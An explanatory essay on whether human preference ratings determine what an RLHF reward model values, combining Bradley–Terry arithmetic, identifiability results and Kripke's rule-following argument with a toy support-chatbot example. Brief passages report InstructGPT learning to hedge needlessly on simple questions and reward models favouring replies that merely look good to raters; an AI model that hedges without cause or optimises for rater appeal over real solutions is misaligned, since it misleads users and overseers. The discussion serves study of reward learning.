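# Whether human ratings determine what a reward model values, and whether they need interpreting

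## How ratings train a reward model, and what "values" can mean here

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a reply and returns a numerical score for the reply. Developers train it on recorded human judgements, usually choices of the better of two replies to the same prompt, until the replies people would choose tend to score higher. They then use the scores to train a second AI system, usually a chatbot. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes it as the dominant way of fine-tuning language models on human preferences.

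People who work on reward models often describe them as carrying human preferences or values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes reward models as central to aligning language models with human values. This way of speaking assumes that a reward model values some things over others, and that human choices influence which. But a recorded choice shows only that a rater picked one reply over another. Do enough such choices determine what the model values, or does someone have to interpret them first? To answer this, it helps to know what happens to a choice after a rater makes it.

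### From a choice to a score

The method took its modern form in research on tasks other than language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and asked which clip was better. Contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. The researchers wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

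OpenAI's InstructGPT extended the method to a broad range of written requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as raters and assembled some 33,000 prompts for the reward model, many of them from customers. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine replies. A ranking of four replies contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, and each pair becomes one rating, a record of which reply ranked higher. Some developers also ask raters to grade how much better the winner was, but most discard the grade before training and keep only which reply won, according to *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on the method.

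The network starts as a base model, a language model trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The base model turns a prompt and a reply into a long list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B, a widely used model). Developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small one that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the score as r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where x is the prompt, y the reply, φ the list of numbers and η the weights. In practice, training adjusts the whole network, so φ changes along with η.

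What connects scores to choices is an assumption that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper of 1952. The chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.731, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73 times in 100. Christiano and colleagues compare this with chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. As in chess, the zero is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every score leaves each prediction unchanged, so a score of 2 is meaningful only relative to another score. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that replies written by the raters averaged zero.

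Training needs a measure of how badly the current scores fit the ratings. For one pair this measure, the loss, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

| Score of chosen reply minus score of rejected reply | Predicted chance of the rater's actual choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |

The training algorithm changes the network in small steps that lower the average loss. Each rating pushes on the gap between two scores with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The strength is 0.269 for a choice the model gave a probability of 0.731, and 0.731 for a choice it gave 0.269, so unexpected ratings change the network most. Lambert notes that developers usually go through the ratings only once because more passes tend to make the network fit the particular pairs too closely.

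The reward model's scores are then used to train the second system. That system writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the system's starting behaviour. Christian and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result, in which a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × score). A larger β means a weaker penalty. If β is 1 and two replies were equally likely before training, a reply that scores one point higher than the other will be about 2.72 times as likely afterwards.

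Some developers instead prompt an ordinary language model to act as the judge. Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model.

### A support chatbot and three ratings

An imaginary case makes the arithmetic easy to follow. A company runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions, and it builds a reward model that scores replies on two features only, accuracy and length, each on a scale with equal units. (A real model works with thousands of features, most of which nobody has named.) The score is a weighted sum,

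score = a × accuracy + b × length,

and training sets the weights a and b. The company has three past comparisons, one about a refund, one about a lost password and one about a late delivery. In all three the rater preferred the reply that was one unit more accurate and one unit longer than its rival.

Suppose training produces weights that score each chosen reply one point above the rejected one. The model then gives each of the three choices a probability of 0.731, and all three together a probability of 0.39. Weights that produce a two-point gap fit the ratings better, raising those probabilities to 0.881 and 0.68. Since no rating in the set conflicts with the others, a wider gap always fits better, and the gap stops growing only when the company stops training or penalizes large weights.

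### Whose values, and in what sense

Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that "value" has two meanings in this field. In reinforcement learning it is a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it is a moral or ethical principle, and papers do not always distinguish the two. Here, what a reward model values means what it counts as better or worse in a reply. Philosophers would call this the content of its scores, meaning what the scores are about. As a practical test, Christian and colleagues have a reward model score the words in its vocabulary as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and look at which kinds of word score highest. This is a good way to find a pattern in the scores, but a further step is needed to infer from that pattern what the model counts as good.

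Values in this sense are different from the raters' own values. Raters are paid workers who are given instructions, and Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, lists as an open question whether they follow those instructions or their own values. When InstructGPT's raters were producing training data, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about. The same rater could choose a reply under one instruction and reject it under the other without any change in their own values.

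The system that developers train on the scores differs from the reward model, too. It keeps habits from earlier training. In the formula above, with β at 1, a reply that the system was ten times less likely to write than its rival will still be the rarer one after training, even if it scores a point more. Developers also add other terms to the score. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, combined an existing open reward model with a penalty that grows with the length of the reply. For that stage, it used the prompts from a public set of human ratings but not the ratings themselves. If the support company added a large enough length penalty, its chatbot could learn to write short replies even though its reward model scored long ones higher.

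One small failure of InstructGPT involved all of these levels. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, the system listed many factors and several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would most likely just explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the problem began with their instruction to reward epistemic humility. Raters who followed it would tend to choose replies that hedged, the reward model would learn to score such replies higher, and the trained system would then hedge even on simple questions. If they were right, the hedging may not have come from anything that raters valued in an answer to a simple question.

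### Cause, evidence and what makes it true

If the company's reward model gives a high score to a long and accurate reply about refunds, the causes of that score are historical and include the base model, the three ratings and the training run. Ouyang and colleagues gave an unusually candid account of this history for InstructGPT. The raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and for most of the project those customers came off a waiting list that OpenAI had started with its own employees. The paper says the resulting model was aligned to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people" rather than to any broader notion of human values.

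What the ratings are evidence of is a separate question. The three choices might be evidence that the raters care about accuracy, that a guideline told them to favour it, or that a longer reply looks more careful at a glance. They might also be evidence that the chosen replies really were better. Technical papers tend to pick an answer in passing. Christiano and colleagues treat the reward as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments", and Liu and colleagues describe feedback as partial observations of an underlying utility function. Both descriptions assume that there is something definite behind the choices for the ratings to reveal. Coyne adds that developers rarely make explicit whether the raters' judgements are meant to serve as evidence or as something else.

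A further question is what makes it true that the model values accuracy, length, or anything else. This differs from asking what caused the model's values or what counts as evidence of them. An aircraft's pressure altimeter illustrates this. It is a barometer with a dial marked in feet. Air pressure moves the needle, and the needle's position is evidence of the pressure and, less reliably, of the height. Neither fact explains why the reading is about height. Perhaps the markings on the dial explain it, or the purpose the instrument was built for, or the way pilots use it. If the pressure falls while the aircraft is on the runway, the needle climbs. The altimeter then gives the wrong height, possibly by hundreds of feet, even though it is measuring pressure correctly.

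Someone could hold that a reward model's training history makes it true that the model values one thing rather than another, or that the pattern of its scores does. Either view needs an argument, and naming the causes of a score or observing that ratings are good evidence does not provide one.

### What counts as an error

The answer determines when the model has made a mistake. Suppose the support company's model is given a fourth pair of replies and scores the longer one higher, even though the longer one gets the refund deadline wrong and the shorter one gets it right. If the raters' concern for accuracy fixes the model's values, the score is an error that the company should correct. If the finished network fixes them, the score may accurately reflect a value the company never wanted, and the mistake was building that model. The old ratings include no pair like this one, and they fit more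 than one set of values.

Developers measure a reward model's error by checking how often it gives the higher score to the reply that a rater chose. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models matched the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4 per cent of the time and those of raters in the group left out 69.6 per cent of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which the raters agreed with one another, 72.6 per cent.

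The model still fails to match more than a quarter of the choices, and the measure counts each of these as an error by the model. Some may be slips by the rater. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that a rater answers at random one time in ten, which lowers the predicted chance for a one-point gap from 0.731 to 0.708 and caps all predictions at 0.95. But calling a particular choice a slip means judging it by something other than the choice itself. Most pairs in the InstructGPT data had only one rater, so a slip in those pairs looks the same as a considered judgement.

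*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that the comparisons have no unambiguous ground truth. It adds that testing a system with the same pool of raters shows only that the system fits their ratings, not whether those ratings "capture what we really care about". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers agreed on about 65 per cent of the hardest comparisons and 80 per cent of the easiest, but on about 95 per cent of those they had discussed. Some of them presumably changed their minds, so a reward model trained on their first choices would be wrong by the standard of their later ones.

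## Why a finite set of ratings fits many different values

The support company's three ratings do not show whether its raters cared about accuracy or length. More ratings would partly solve this, but a philosophical argument from 1982 suggests that some of the difficulty would remain however many the company collected. More recent mathematical work describes precisely what even unlimited comparisons leave undetermined.

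### Plus and quus

The argument comes from Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Kripke drew it from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, though he doubted Wittgenstein would have approved of every step.

Suppose that a bookkeeper has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that she should have said 5. He agrees that 125 is the sum of the two numbers. His claim is that she never meant addition by "+". She meant another function, which Kripke calls quus:

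x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her past answers agree with quus, because quus and plus give the same result for every pair of numbers she has met. She cannot reply that she once told herself to answer 125, because she had never considered this question. She will naturally say that she is applying the same function as before, but she still has to show which function that was. Kripke points out, in a passage that Sider reproduces in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, that a person's past contains only "a finite number of examples" of the function.

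The sceptic admits that his suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about the bookkeeper must make it false, and he lets her cite anything, including her behaviour, her memories and whatever went through her mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* distinguishes two requirements for such a fact. It must make it true that she meant plus rather than quus, and it must show that 125 is the answer she ought to give, not just the answer she will give.

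She might cite the method she learned as a child, in which she adds x and y by counting out x marbles, counting out y marbles, pushing the heaps together and counting them all. The sceptic answers that she has counted only finitely many heaps. Perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", a procedure that gives the same results as counting for every heap she has handled and the results quus would give for the rest. If she explains "count" by a further rule, he can reinterpret the words of that rule too. Kripke's sceptic considers about ten facts that might settle what she meant, including her dispositions to answer and the greater simplicity of plus, and rejects them all.

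### Rival scores for the support chatbot

Kripke wrote about the meaning of words. *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* (Seo and Thorson, 2022) applied Wittgenstein's remarks on rules to ethical rules programmed into AI systems. Neither work discusses reward models, but the argument easily applies to them because developers train a reward model on a finite list of examples and then use it on new ones.

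In each of the company's three past comparisons, the rater chose the reply that was one unit more accurate and one unit longer. If the score is accuracy alone (r = accuracy), each chosen reply scores one point more than the rejected one, and the three choices together have a probability of 0.731³, or about 0.39, as before. If the score is length alone (r = length), the gaps and probabilities are the same. Any weights a on accuracy and b on length that add up to one fit equally well, including a = 5 and b = −4, which reward accuracy heavily and penalise length.

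These scores rank a new pair of replies differently. Reply A has an accuracy of 2 and a length of 1, and reply B has an accuracy of 1 and a length of 3.

| Score | Probability of the three past choices | Score of A minus score of B | Predicted chance that a rater prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.39 | 1 | 0.731 |
| Length | 0.39 | −2 | 0.119 |
| Half accuracy, half length | 0.39 | −0.5 | 0.378 |

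More ratings can settle this disagreement. If a rater chooses A, that rating favours accuracy over length by a factor of about six, and three such ratings favour it by a factor of about 230. With enough repeated ratings of both kinds of pair, the company could calculate the two weights by solving two equations, since the old kind of pair gives the value of a + b and the new kind gives the value of a − 2b.

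The calculation works because the company assumed that the score is a weighted sum of accuracy and length. Without that assumption, a score can behave like quus. For example, a score could equal accuracy for replies about refunds, passwords and deliveries, and minus accuracy for replies about anything else. It would fit the three past choices exactly as well as accuracy does, and would fit a million more ratings on those topics just as well. But when a customer asks how to cancel an account, the less accurate reply scores higher.

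The company could have raters compare replies about cancellations, and their choices would soon count against this score, but not against a score that reverses on a topic no rater has seen yet. For each such score, some possible rating would count against it, but no finite set of ratings would count against them all.

Most engineers would call such a score absurd, and a network trained on the company's ratings would probably not learn it. But the score fits the ratings perfectly, so something else must rule it out, such as its complexity or the way networks learn.

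Telling raters to choose the more accurate reply would not help either. They have applied the word "accurate" to a limited number of replies, so a sceptic can argue, as Kripke's sceptic did about "count", that their past use of the word also fits a different meaning. A mild version of this problem comes up in ordinary work. For example, InstructGPT's written instructions left some edge cases open.

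### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Suppose now that the company can collect as many ratings as it likes and that raters choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Each rating still compares two replies to the same prompt. Take any score r and add to it a number f(x) that depends only on the prompt x, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). Then for any two replies A and B,

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + f(x)] − [r(x, B) + f(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

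The predicted choices depend only on this difference, so r and r′ make the same predictions. Conversely, two scores that predict the same probability for every pair of replies to a prompt must have the same differences, so they can differ only by a constant. Unlimited comparisons therefore fix the score up to one constant for each prompt.

The ratings do not determine how replies to different prompts compare. Suppose a reply about refunds scores 4 and a reply about passwords scores 1. Adding 10 to the score of every password reply changes no prediction, but it puts the password reply ahead, 11 to 4. The company therefore cannot use the scores to find out which topics its chatbot handles worst. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility for this reason. The company's two-feature score does rank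 a reply with an accuracy of 3 above an equally long one with an accuracy of 2 whatever the topics, but that ranking comes from the company's decision to use one formula for every topic, not from any rating.

Adding the same constant to the score of every reply to a prompt changes neither the order of the replies nor the gaps between their scores. It also doesn't change the chatbot that the company trains on the scores. In the formula for the ideal result of training, the constant multiplies the weight of every reply to the prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method of training a chatbot without a separate reward model, proves both points.

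Even within a single prompt, ratings can determine the gap between two replies' scores only if a chain of comparisons links the replies. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare a reply from one pair with a reply from the other, the ratings don't determine the gap between A and C. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) therefore defines identifiability (whether the data can single out one set of scores) relative to the network of comparisons people have made. Almost every new chatbot reply is one that nobody has compared with anything. A reward model can score it only because it resembles replies in the training data, and *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores can be meaningfully compared only between items that similar training comparisons connect.

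Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure of this called "connectivity", which is low when two scores can nearly agree on the training pairs and still differ widely on the replies that matter. They prove an upper bound on the model's error that loosens as connectivity falls. So a million more ratings on refunds may help the company less than a few hundred on cancellations.

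### When the missing information matters

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the reward function is used, as the constant for each prompt shows. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the true reward function is R\*, a learner with unlimited data ends up with some function R′ that would have produced the same data. The ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if every such R′ gives the same result in that use.

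In tasks like those Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots to do, an agent moves from state to state and collects some reward at each step. If raters compare only complete runs, their choices don't determine how the reward is spread over the steps. For example, a reward model could add 2 to the reward for the step that enters some intermediate state and subtract 2 from the reward for the step that leaves it. If later rewards aren't discounted, the total for every complete run stays the same, so every comparison does too.

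*From r to Q* (2024) extends the result to language models, where each step adds a token (a word or part of a word) to the reply. Many ways of rewarding individual tokens produce the same preferences between whole replies. If a rater prefers a reply that apologises and then states the refund deadline, that choice alone does not show whether the rater preferred it for the apology or for the deadline.

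Skalse and colleagues show that raters who sometimes make mistakes can reveal more than raters who never do. If raters always choose the better reply, their choices show the order of the replies but not the size of the gaps between their scores, so doubling every score would fit the choices just as well. If they choose the better reply 73 times in 100, that frequency implies a gap of one point.

The distances between scores matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three outcomes score 0, 1 and 3. A coin toss between the worst and the best is worth 1.5 on average, which beats the middle outcome. If the scores are 0, 2 and 3, the order is the same but the middle outcome beats the coin toss. An agent that knew only the order could not tell which to choose.

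Skalse and colleagues point out that this benefit depends heavily on raters' mistakes following the assumed pattern exactly and on raters seeing each pair many times. When most pairs have a single rater, as in the InstructGPT data, much of the information about distances in a reward model's scores must come from the formula and from pooling pairs that the network treats as similar.

They also consider steps that can never occur in the training environment. Comparisons don't constrain the reward for these steps, so R′ can agree with R\* on every step that can occur in training and take any value on the rest. This is the closest analogue to quus in their mathematics. If a developer moves the system to an environment where such steps do occur, R′ is not guaranteed to match R\* on them, and the learned reward there depends mostly on the built-in tendencies of the learning algorithm.

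Smaller changes are enough to cause errors when values are learned from demonstrations of good behaviour. Suppose an action leads to outcome P or outcome Q with equal chances. Demonstrations can show that the action is worth 1 on average without showing whether P is worth 0 and Q is worth 2, or the other way round. If Q later happens only one time in ten, the action is worth 0.2 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Comparisons of complete runs avoid this problem because the raters see which outcome occurred.

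These results show whether an ambiguity could cause harm but not how much. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) give a way to measure the harm. Their "feasible set" contains every reward function that fits the feedback. They observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward function. They propose instead to choose whatever does least badly in the worst case.

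To apply their method to replies A and B, suppose the weights a and b lie between 0 and 1 and add up to one. Then the score of A minus the score of B is a − 2b = 3a − 2, which runs from −2 (only length counts) to 1 (only accuracy counts). The safest estimate is the midpoint, −0.5, which can be wrong by at most 1.5. This worst-case error measures how uninformative the three ratings are about this pair. Equal weights would also give −0.5, but the midpoint is chosen as a precaution and is not evidence that the raters weigh accuracy and length equally.

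### When raters do not follow the formula

The results so far mostly assume that raters choose according to some underlying score. Suppose instead that raters prefer a brief reply to a detailed one, the detailed reply to a friendly one, and the friendly reply to the brief one, each time by 73 to 27. No three scores can produce this cycle. Bradley–Terry training fits it best by giving all three replies the same score, which wrongly predicts an even split for every pair.

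Pukdee and colleagues prove that training always approaches the nearest set of choice probabilities that some score could produce, whether or not the real choices have that form. In their check on simulated data, the model's predicted probabilities after 131,072 comparisons were off by an average of about 2.8 percentage points when the choices had that form and 6.6 points when they did not. On their account, the ratings directly record how often people prefer one reply to another, and getting from those frequencies to a score requires a further assumption.

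*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who do have a score in mind but do not always pay full attention to it. In its model, the log-odds of a choice (the quantity that the Bradley–Terry model equates with the difference in scores) are

log-odds = attention × difference in reward + default,

where the default is a pull towards one reply that has nothing to do with its reward. A choice rate of 73 per cent means log-odds of 1. The rater may have paid full attention (1) to a reward difference of 1, with no default. Or the rater may have paid a quarter of full attention to a difference of 4. It is also possible that the chosen reply was worse by 1 and that a default of 2 in favour of longer replies outweighed the difference.

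More ratings of the same kind only measure the 73 per cent more precisely. The paper proves that, for any reward function, some set of defaults reproduces the data. Neither a larger network nor a prior (an initial assumption about which rewards are likely) helps, because all the explanations fit the data equally well. So the data no longer determine the ranking within a prompt, which the missing constant did not affect. If researchers could show that there were no defaults, they could recover the ranking, since attention cannot be negative, but not the sizes of the gaps.

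How worrying this is depends on what else a company knows about its raters. If it gave the same raters more time, or asked them to explain their choices, it might find good evidence that length was distracting them. But that evidence would be about the raters' attention, and the company could not have gotten it from the original ratings.

### Whether the philosophical and statistical problems are the same

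Kripke's problem differs in what it takes for granted from the statistical problem of fitting a curve through too few points, though the quus-like score for the chatbot makes them look alike. Skalse and colleagues assume a true reward function, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses the same framework, does too. Lazzati and Metelli assume an unknown target. The question in all three works is whether a learner could find that reward or target. Kripke's sceptic lets the bookkeeper remember her past perfectly and asks whether anything in that past amounts to her having meant plus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his worry as metaphysical rather than epistemological, because if no fact settles what she meant, there is nothing for her to remember or forget.

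The remedies also differ. A statistician can often reduce an ambiguity by collecting a new kind of rating, adding another source of data or restricting the scores under consideration. But if the bookkeeper works out another thousand sums, the sceptic can reinterpret those too. If she considers only sensible functions, he will ask which fact about her rules out the others.

The statistics also don't establish which answer the bookkeeper ought to give, which is what the sceptic demands to know. Skalse and colleagues, like most people in the field, treat a rater's less frequent choices as mistakes, but the frequencies would be the same if the rater sometimes had good reasons for those choices.

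Still, the statistical results bear on the philosophical question, in a way that depends on whether ratings are only evidence of the model's values or determine them. If ratings are only evidence, the constant for each prompt is something the company does not know. Its raters might well think the refund reply better than the password reply, but nobody has asked them. If the ratings determine what the model values, there is no fact about which of the two replies it values more, because the ratings don't settle it. On this view, each proof that ratings cannot identify some feature of a score is also a proof that the model has no definite value in that respect. Anyone who doubts this, perhaps because the finished network gives both replies definite scores, needs to say what other facts help to fix the model's values.

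### L. A. Paul's question

When Brian Christian gave a talk at Yale about his book *The Alignment Problem*, L. A. Paul, a philosopher in the audience, raised a different difficulty. The forum post *A philosopher's critique of RLHF* transcribes the exchange. Christian had described the simulated robot that learned a backflip from ratings, and Paul replied that its raters already knew what a backflip was. She thought the harder cases were entirely new kinds of event, such as a pandemic, the arrival of the internet or a president who does not follow the rule of law. Such events can change so much that the old judgements about what is better no longer hold.

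Christian answered by talking about models with calibrated uncertainty. Paul distinguished being unsure whether something is A, B or C from meeting something one cannot classify at all. Her distinction applies to the feasible set too. Lazzati and Metelli's method guards against the worst reward function in the set, but every function in the set scores the same list of states and actions, drawn up in advance, so the worst case leaves out any new event that is not on the list.

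Her question also differs from Kripke's. Nobody seriously doubts that 68 + 57 is 125, and Kripke asks what makes that the right answer for the bookkeeper to give. In Paul's cases, people may not yet have an answer. Suppose the support company lets its chatbot issue refunds as well as describe them. A short and accurate reply can now send money to the wrong person, which none of the replies compared in the three old ratings could do. The company can ask its raters about the new replies, and they will probably have sensible views about refunds at once.

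It is less clear that they would for the larger changes Paul had in mind. One reader of the post suggested training a model to ask questions whenever it is confused about what people prefer. Another replied that in some cases several answers would all be compatible with how people have been so far, and that picking one is more like creating the answer than finding out which was right. Paul did not develop her question into an argument, and the exchange does not establish how common such cases are. When they occur, a new rating would help form the preference that the developers meant it to record.

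## The view that matching raters' choices is enough

One response to this ambiguity is that a reward model's values may simply be the function that best predicts raters' choices, since developers train the model to predict which reply a rater will choose. On this behaviour-matching view, a new case has a definite answer whenever raters would make a definite choice about it. If the support company's raters would choose the more accurate of two replies about cancelling an account, that reply is better, and nobody has to work out what the raters had in mind.

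### The case for the view

The view fits the way training works, and it also gives the company a simple procedure. When the model gives a higher score to the longer reply with the wrong refund deadline, the company can show the pair to many raters and see which reply they choose, without needing a theory of ethics. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, quote a 2018 paper in which Leike and colleagues present this as an advantage, claiming that reward modelling is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as there is enough feedback.

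Economists have long treated choices in a similar way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of the whole approach, traces it to revealed preference, the idea that a person's choices show what they prefer. Mathematicians have proved that if someone's preferences obey certain consistency axioms, a single utility function can represent them. The function can be just a compact description of the person's choices, without corresponding to anything in their head, and a behaviour-matcher can think of a reward model's scores the same way.

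Some experts describe reward models in ways that fit this modest view. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick say they use the name "reward model" because it matches the model's use as an optimisation target, which they contrast with an accurate representation of human values. Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Willison's blog (2024), called a reward model "just a vibe check" that gives high scores to the replies raters statistically seem to like. If nobody claims that the scores represent values behind the raters' choices, then the choices' failure to reveal such values is no objection.

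But neither description was meant to defend the view. Karpathy was contrasting what looks good to raters with actually solving the problem. "Optimisation target" describes what developers do with a score and leaves open what the score is about. Lambert and colleagues also point out that the method rests on old assumptions, including that human preferences exist and that all of them can be measured. Some behavioural economists doubt the first assumption and treat "preference" as a tool for indirectly capturing a mixture of habits, duties and legal constraints. Someone who thinks matching raters' choices is enough can accept that, because the view requires only that people choose in regular ways.

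### Dispositions and natural functions

The company's three actual ratings fit accuracy and length equally well, so the view needs more than past choices. The obvious addition is what raters would choose if asked. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, illustrates the idea with an invented word, "karatakai", which people use for the colour of a certain ripe fruit. When they come across a shade they have never seen before, their past use of the word doesn't settle whether "karatakai" applies to it, but they may already have been disposed to apply the word or to withhold it. Semantic dispositionalism is the theory that such dispositions determine what words refer to.

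Guardo writes about words, but the idea also applies to ratings. Raters have dispositions to choose between many replies they have never seen, and their recorded choices are a small sample of those dispositions. The score that reverses on topics no rater has seen fits the sample, but it conflicts with how the raters would choose between replies about cancellations, even if the company never asks them to.

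Another addition is a preference for simple or natural functions. The philosopher David Lewis used it in 1983 against the suggestion that someone who seems to add might really mean quus, a function that matches addition only for small numbers. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) quotes the passage, in which Lewis says that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas "quadding is worse by a disjunction". Lewis thought quus was a less eligible thing to mean because it joins two different procedures with an "or", a defect that the score that reverses shares.

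Lewis appealed to naturalness, which differs from simplicity of description. How simple a function looks depends on the language. In a language with a short word for quus and none for plus, a speaker would need an extra clause to define addition. Lewis wanted a ranking of properties that did not depend on anyone's vocabulary, and he had independent reasons to believe in one, since his account of laws of nature relied on it.

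It is unclear how much either ranking helps with reward models. Length is much simpler than accuracy. A one-line program can count the words in a reply, but a program that measured accuracy would need the company's refund policy and much other information. If we use simplicity to decide between them, raters who chose the longer and more accurate replies valued length. Naturalness might give a better answer, but it is hard to say whether length or accuracy is more natural. The philosopher Paul Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both the properties in scientific laws and mathematical functions, and a function that scores replies to customers seems at least as hard to cover.

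Engineers have good reason to prefer simple functions because doing so can help them predict new data, but this reason does not depend on the truth being simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a recent defence of Occam's razor from learning theory, in which Sterkenburg expressly avoids assuming that the true or best hypothesis is simple. So the company can choose a simple score because it expects good predictions from it, but this does not give it a reason to believe that the raters care about something simple.

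The Stanford entry reports another objection to Lewis, that people know what they mean by "plus" without comparing hypotheses for naturalness. This objection has some force for raters, who can often say straight away why they chose a reply. It is much weaker for the reward model, since nobody supposes that the model knows its own values this effortlessly.

### Kripke's objections to dispositions

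The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts Kripke's difficulties with dispositions under finitude, systematic error and normativity.

Finitude is a problem because some numbers are too large for anyone to add. A person has no disposition to give their sum, so her dispositions fit both addition and a version of quus that differs from addition only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions are unlimited in a similar way. A glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian answered that the glass could have the same physical make-up on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. What she would do with such a brain does not show what she is disposed to do now.

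Guardo sets out a more careful reply from Jared Warren. Someone adding two enormous numbers would die before she finished, but for any given column of digits, she is disposed to add it correctly. Warren counts these linked dispositions as a composite disposition to give the right sum.

This works for addition because a fixed rule combines the columns. A rater comparing two replies of a million pages each could judge any one page, but no agreed rule combines judgements of pages into a judgement of the whole, and two pages that look fine separately may contradict each other. Customers of a support chatbot rarely get replies that long, so a rater's finite capacity hardly matters there. It matters more when a reply is a large computer program that no rater could check.

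The problem of error is more serious for ratings. People are disposed to make mistakes, and if their dispositions determine what counts as correct, their mistakes count as correct too. A rater may be disposed both to choose the longer of two replies after glancing at them for four seconds and to choose the accurate one if given ten minutes.

Warren answers by counting only some dispositions. On his account, a person means addition by "+" if she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations and gives it again when she rechecks. A situation is normal if nothing such as drink, exhaustion or mind-altering chemicals in the air is interfering with her thinking. Applying this test to ratings would discard the choices of tired raters. It would also leave many pairs of replies with no settled winner, because 73 times in 100, if that is how often a rater would make a choice, is hardly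 an overwhelming majority.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a sober and rested person could still mean some other function and consistently get it wrong. To rule this out, Warren would have to include in his description of normal situations that the person means addition, which is what he was trying to explain. Similarly, rested raters may consistently prefer a confident reply to a correct one. Whether this is a mistake or a preference depends on what they value, which being well rested doesn't determine.

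Guardo makes a different point, which he calls the Privilege Argument. Even if Warren has found a class of dispositions that match addition perfectly, he still has to explain why people's sober dispositions determine meaning and their dispositions to answer when drunk do not. Guardo thinks this demand is fair because scientists satisfy similar ones. For example, when neuroscientists identify stored general knowledge with facts about the neocortex, they can give reasons for picking that part of the brain, such as what happens to patients with damage there.

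The company must also justify counting only choices made after ten minutes' thought. If its reason is that those choices are more often accurate, it is using accuracy to select the dispositions that were supposed to establish whether accuracy is what matters. If it appeals instead to what raters would choose under ideal conditions, it has moved to a different view, on which an idealised rater determines the values.

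Kripke's remaining objection is that a disposition concerns what someone will do, whereas meaning concerns what they should do. In an earlier paper, *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning*, Guardo complained that neither Kripke nor his followers had spelled this argument out in full. Many philosophers now reply that meaning creates only conditional obligations. For example, if you want to give the true answer to 68 + 57, you should say 125, and a dispositionalist can agree with that.

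Even a conditional obligation is hard for the behaviour-matching view to explain. The company wants to say that, if the model is to do its job, it should not score a wrong deadline above a right one. But if the raters' dispositions define the job, and nearly all the raters would choose the reply with the wrong deadline, then that reply counts as better. The view can treat one rater's choice as a mistake when the others would not repeat it, but it cannot do the same for a mistake they all share.

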